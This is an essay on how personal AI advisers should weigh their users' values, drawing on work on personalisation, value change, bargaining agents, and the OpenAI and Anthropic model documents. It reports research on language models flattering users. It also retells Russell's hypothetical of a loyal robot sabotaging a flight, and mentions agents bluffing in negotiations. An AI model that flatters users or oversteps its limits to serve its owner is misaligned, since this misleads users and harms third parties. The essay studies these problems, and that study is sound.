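An adviser doesn't need to know a person's values if one option is best under every reasonable weighting. Suppose a new drug scores 0.95 for both length and quality. It is the best treatment for anyone whose w is between about 0.06 and 0.94, which includes Ana and Ben, although they still disagree about which of the other treatments is best. Many requests for advice are like this. For example, people with different savings goals can all benefit from avoiding a fund that charges more than an otherwise identical one.

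If no option is best for everyone, a generic adviser can set out the trade-off and leave the choice open. Compared with the original drug, surgery adds 0.4 to length of life and takes 0.5 from quality, while no treatment adds 0.3 to quality and takes 0.5 from length. A real adviser would describe these differences in months and symptoms. They are the same for Ana and Ben, and each can use them to find their own best treatment. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* describes this as part of shared decision-making, in which the clinician also asks what matters most to the patient and discusses how each option fits.

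Leaving the choice open also suits people who don't have a settled w. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that when a person's best options are on a par, meaning that none is better but they aren't exactly equal, an AI system can't discover which one the person should prefer, though it can help them think and then commit to one. Some choices also lead to experiences so new that the person can't know beforehand how much they will value them, and Villiger thinks AI can't supply that knowledge. A patient who has never lived with a serious disability may be in this position when considering surgery.

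An adviser that sets out the options still has to make some judgement about what people value, because it must decide which options and facts to include. Villiger notes that choosing from an AI system's shortlist can be rational, since looking further takes time. But if the adviser listed only the two best treatments for a reasonable person with w = 0.5, those would be the drug and surgery. Ben would then choose the drug and might never learn that he could do better with no treatment.

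## When should a personal adviser depart from its user's preferences?

When a choice affects only Ana and she can answer questions, advice based on her own values usually serves her better than advice meant for a reasonable person. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, the computer scientist Cristina Gârbacea (2026) argues that language models in general should learn what each person wants, because a model trained on pooled preferences suits an average user who may not exist.

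### The case for personal service

Suppose 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful caveats. A model trained on the average will be direct, so the 40% will never get the caveats they want. Someone with minority tastes in length, formality and detail will be poorly served on all three. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, because the 40% can have their caveats without anyone else losing directness. She adds that most raters are English-speaking, Western and educated, so the average leaves out many users.

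One objection is that most users already seem satisfied. Gârbacea replies that they have never tried a personalised model, so they can't know what they are missing. That may be true, but it doesn't show they are missing much. Her main evidence is that personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on the LaMP benchmark. LaMP mostly tests whether a model can imitate a person, for instance by writing a headline as a particular journalist would. At predicting which responses real people prefer, personalised reward models have beaten ordinary ones by about one percentage point at most. The Pareto improvement depends on the model learning people's preferences correctly, and for now the model may often do better to ask them.

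Gârbacea would decide what to personalise by asking whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects others. She would let models adapt style, format and technical level freely, but adapt to people's values on sensitive topics only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the model has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety information and protection for third parties would stay the same for everybody.

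That test doesn't explain why an adviser shouldn't change the facts to suit its user. If an adviser played down the risks of surgery because Ana likes good news, she would suffer most of the harm herself. A better explanation is that she needs to know the true risks to work out which treatment gives her what she values. An adviser can therefore have good reason to disappoint Ana even when nobody else is involved.

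### When the user may be mistaken

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor". The user tells it which moral principles she accepts, and it collects the relevant facts and works out what those principles imply. If Ana wants to avoid clothes made with forced labour, it could check far more suppliers than she would. It might then advise against buying a coat she wants. That advice would go against her preference in the shop but follow from a principle she chose.

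Ana might respond by giving up the principle. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine someone who asks for utilitarian advice, finds it too demanding and concludes that he isn't a utilitarian after all. He may have learned something about his values, or he may be making excuses. Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025). An adviser that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values he started with, and one that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever he says now.

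Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of the person she hopes to become. It recommends whatever is most likely to bring the first closer to the second. Suppose a generous host offers Ana a meat dish, and the adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian. She answers that she doesn't. There are three possible explanations:

- The adviser misunderstood her from the start.
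- She used to want to be a vegetarian and has changed her mind.
- She still wants to be one, but the food smells good.

If Ana is honest and knows herself well, the adviser can tell the first two cases apart by whether she says she never wanted this or no longer wants it. But she might say the same things in the third case. Lang proposes that the adviser reason with her. It can ask what changed, and whether she kept other commitments that once felt just as hard. A sudden, large and poorly explained change should need more explanation than a small one. Ana has to explain only why the adviser should believe her values have changed. She doesn't have to defend the new ones, and the decision remains hers. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models as they are.

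This isn't a reliable test, though a good friend might behave this way. Lang suggests that feeling torn or ashamed is evidence of a lapse, while feeling distant from the old value is evidence of a real change. But someone who has left a strict religion may feel guilty about eating forbidden food for years. Lang acknowledges the problem with the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his declared principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

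The adviser also needs a theory of how people's values change, and Lang argues that this theory can't be personal. Suppose the adviser used Ana's own theory and she then revised it. The adviser would have to use the old theory to decide whether to accept the new one. If it accepted the new theory, it would abandon the one it had just relied on. So even in an adviser built around one person, the developer chooses this theory, and will probably choose the same one for everybody.

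### Comparing a person's present and future selves

Values can also change after a decision that is hard to reverse. The person in Broome's earlier example cares mostly about excitement at 25 and mostly about comfort at 75, and two functions, U and V, described those preferences equally well at every age. Suppose this person must choose one way of life now and keep it, and an adviser tries to be fair to both ages by adding the person's utility at 25 to their utility at 75.

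| | Comfortable life | Exciting life |
|---|---|---|
| U at 25 plus U at 75 | 3 | 3 |
| V at 25 plus V at 75 | 7.33 | 8.67 |

The two lives score equally under U, but the exciting one scores higher under V. The adviser needs an exchange rate to weigh the younger self against the older one, and the person's choices at the two ages don't provide one any better than Ana's and Ben's choices did.

An adviser could avoid the comparison by following the 25-year-old's preferences, since she is the one asking. But many people consult a pensions adviser because they expect to undervalue their old age. The adviser can describe what people who chose each life said about it later, and ask the user how much she wants that to count. She will still be judging at 25, but with better information.

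### Flattery

People may also approve of advice that makes them worse off. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses as better and were more willing to use the model again.

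A developer who trained a personal model on such ratings would teach it to flatter. Asking the same question twice wouldn't expose the problem, because the ratings would look consistent. The models in these experiments weren't personalised, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), by Shomik Jain and colleagues, suggests that personalisation can make flattery worse. The study used two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that models tended to agree with users more when given information about them. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect. The sample was small, and developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

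Gârbacea describes a slower version of the danger, in which an adviser satisfies Ana's present tastes so well that she may never meet anything that would lead her to revise them. Gârbacea replies that people have preferences about their preferences, and many don't want to live in a filter bubble. If Ana is one of them, a personal model can learn this and show her views she disagrees with. For users without this preference, the developer has to decide whether to show them opposing views anyway, and Gârbacea thinks the developer should.

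She also argues that pooled training manipulates people too, by making everyone more alike. That danger is less serious, because a model that knows nothing about Ana can't pick the argument most likely to work on her. Lang's suggestion seems more useful. Unless the user asks for something else, the adviser should influence her as little as it can, by stating facts neutrally and not playing on her emotions. On matters that concern only the user, an adviser can then question a preference, or point out that it conflicts with another, and still leave her to choose.

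### When the choice affects someone else

Ana's treatment didn't affect Ben's, so two loyal advisers could each give their own patient the best option. But many choices do affect other people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a household robot that is completely loyal to its owner, Harriet. She has double-booked her anniversary dinner and a meeting with the Secretary-General of the United Nations, so the robot arranges a computer fault that delays the Secretary-General's plane. Russell then imagines a robot that gives everyone's preferences equal weight. When Harriet comes home hungry and asks for dinner, this robot tells her that people abroad need its help more urgently, and it leaves.

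Nobody would buy the second robot, so it would never help anyone. Russell concludes that a robot that weighs everyone's interests would still need some special loyalty to its owner. But any amount of loyalty between these two extremes requires an exchange rate. Suppose a hospital has one operating slot left this week. Having the operation now instead of next week would raise Ana's utility by 0.1 and Ben's by 0.4, each on their own scale. Let α be the weight Ana's adviser gives to Ben's interests compared with hers, and let k be the number of Ana's units that one of Ben's is worth. The adviser should take the slot for Ana when

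0.1 > α × k × 0.4,

which means when αk is less than 0.25.

| Weight on Ben, α | One of Ben's units is worth, k | What Ana's adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any amount | takes the slot |
| 0.2 | 1 of Ana's | takes the slot |
| 0.2 | 2 of Ana's | leaves it for Ben |
| 1 | 1 of Ana's | leaves it for Ben |
| 1 | 0.2 of Ana's | takes the slot |

Only a completely loyal adviser can ignore k. A developer who sets α to 1 and calls the adviser impartial must still specify k to determine what the adviser will do, and personalised training doesn't supply it.

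Complete loyalty avoids the calculation, but if every patient had a loyal adviser, the slot would go to whoever had the fastest one. Hospitals deal with this by having staff rank patients by need, which compares them openly and by the same rule. An adviser can then be loyal to Ana as a lawyer is to a client, by presenting her case well and obeying the rules of the system. This seems the most practical answer where such a system exists, but it relies on the adviser not cheating, for example by exaggerating her symptoms.

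### Letting personal agents bargain

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, suggests a way to settle conflicts that have no such system. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle many disputes by making deals, as long as deals are easy to make. Usually it takes too much work. Neighbours rarely negotiate over noise, for example, because finding everyone affected and agreeing on terms takes more time than a solution is worth. Krier thinks AI agents given their users' preferences could do both easily and make deals that people never would.

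Suppose playing the drums in the evening is worth £30 to Ben, and quiet is worth £50 to Ana. If Ana has a right to quiet, Ben can't offer enough to change her mind. If Ben has a right to play, Ana's agent can offer his agent £40 for him to stop, and both gain. The evening is quiet in either case. Nobody had to compare Ana's suffering with Ben's pleasure, and no central authority had to learn what either of them wanted.

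Now suppose Ana is poorer and can spare only £20, although the noise bothers her just as much. If Ben has the right to play, she can't pay him enough to stop. If she has the right to quiet, he has to pay her price or stop. So the result depends on what each person owns at the start. Bargaining compares the two people by what they can pay, which is the "one dollar one vote" weighting that Argenziano and Gilboa found in competitive markets. Richer people may also have better agents.

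A government could make bargaining much fairer by giving everyone an equal budget to spend only on such deals, or by giving the stronger rights to people with less money. But it would then have to decide how much each person's claims should count, and agents can't bargain over that before anyone has something to bargain with.

Agents can also bluff, even when negotiating is easy. Ben's agent may claim that drumming is worth £45 to him in order to get a larger payment. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile deal. Their result holds however fast the agents negotiate. Krier's proposal looks most promising for small, frequent conflicts between people of similar means, where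 a missed or slightly unfair deal does little harm.

### Standards that come with a role

The arguments so far have been about whose preferences to serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, argues that preferences are the wrong target, even for an assistant with a single user. People form preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and a ranking of outcomes leaves those reasons out. A person may also have values she can't put on one scale, and then no utility function describes her fully.

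Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on those standards. We already expect professionals to follow such standards. A doctor explains the options and respects a refusal, but won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold just because the patient wants them. Ana's doctor and Ben's doctor can follow the same standards and still recommend different treatments.

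The adviser's role also limits what it has to calculate. An assistant that may not lie to third parties doesn't need to work out whether Harriet's dinner matters more than the Secretary-General's flight. People with very different values may find it easier to agree on a rule like this than on a ranking of outcomes, much as people of different religions can agree on how judges should behave.

People also disagree about professional standards, such as whether a doctor's role allows helping a patient die. If those affected can't agree, somebody has to combine their views, and the difficulties with voting and adding utilities return. Professional standards have also been wrong. Doctors once thought it proper to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. A personal adviser's role also combines those of secretary, tutor, doctor and friend, and nobody has long experience of that combination.

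Standards also don't replace a utility function in the ordinary case. They can require an adviser to ask Ben what matters to him and to respect his answer. But to judge whether the drug or no treatment is better for him, the adviser still needs something like the weight he puts on length of life. The proposal is more convincing as an account of when to use a person's preferences than as an argument against representing them.

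### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Two of the largest AI developers publish documents that work much like standards for a role, though the companies write them themselves. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised Spec has five main values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

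OpenAI rejects the approach of Russell's second robot. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models shouldn't pursue it on their own initiative. The company sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

The Spec also warns that when a user's preferences may be mistaken, a model that privately decides what he really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that he may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made.

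Another example closely resembles Lang's vegetarian. A user has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and order the cake if she does. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report, adds that the model shouldn't ask if she is ordering cupcakes for her child's class. In Lang's terms, OpenAI's models keep to the anchor until they have asked one question, and then follow the user's answer.

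Mowshowitz objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. He has a point, since somebody who asks for help with self-control expects to want the cake later. But a model that refused would be enforcing one of her preferences over another, and it might be wrong about which she would endorse. As a compromise, it could let her decide in advance how hard it should be to get an exception, for example by setting a delay of an hour.

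When users' political values differ, OpenAI distinguishes what they want to achieve from what they want to hear. In one example from its Model Spec, a user who once called herself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still give the arguments on both sides. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one. When she compares job offers, though, the model can use her earlier remark that she likes predictable hours. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the model has to show this assumption and let her correct it.

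*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document for its Claude models, describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec.

In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asked Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only them, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. On divisive political subjects, Anthropic asked Claude to give balanced information by default, comparing it to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. It also wanted Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of making the world less diverse.

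Under either document, an adviser should tell Ben what he would give up by refusing treatment, then help him carry out his choice, even though most patients would choose differently. Chloe, who wants a religious answer to a question about grief, can have one if she asks. The documents differ more in how much they leave to the model. OpenAI gives an order of authority and a rule that later instructions replace earlier ones from the same source. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement of what is good for the person. This may handle unusual cases better, but it makes it harder for users to predict when the model will object.

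Both companies limit what a user can ask for when it would harm other people. Clubic reports another example from the Spec, in which a user wants the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. The model can follow this rule without weighing the user's interests against the airline's. For less clear cases, Anthropic's January text listed factors such as how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. It didn't specify how much each should count, so Claude has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.
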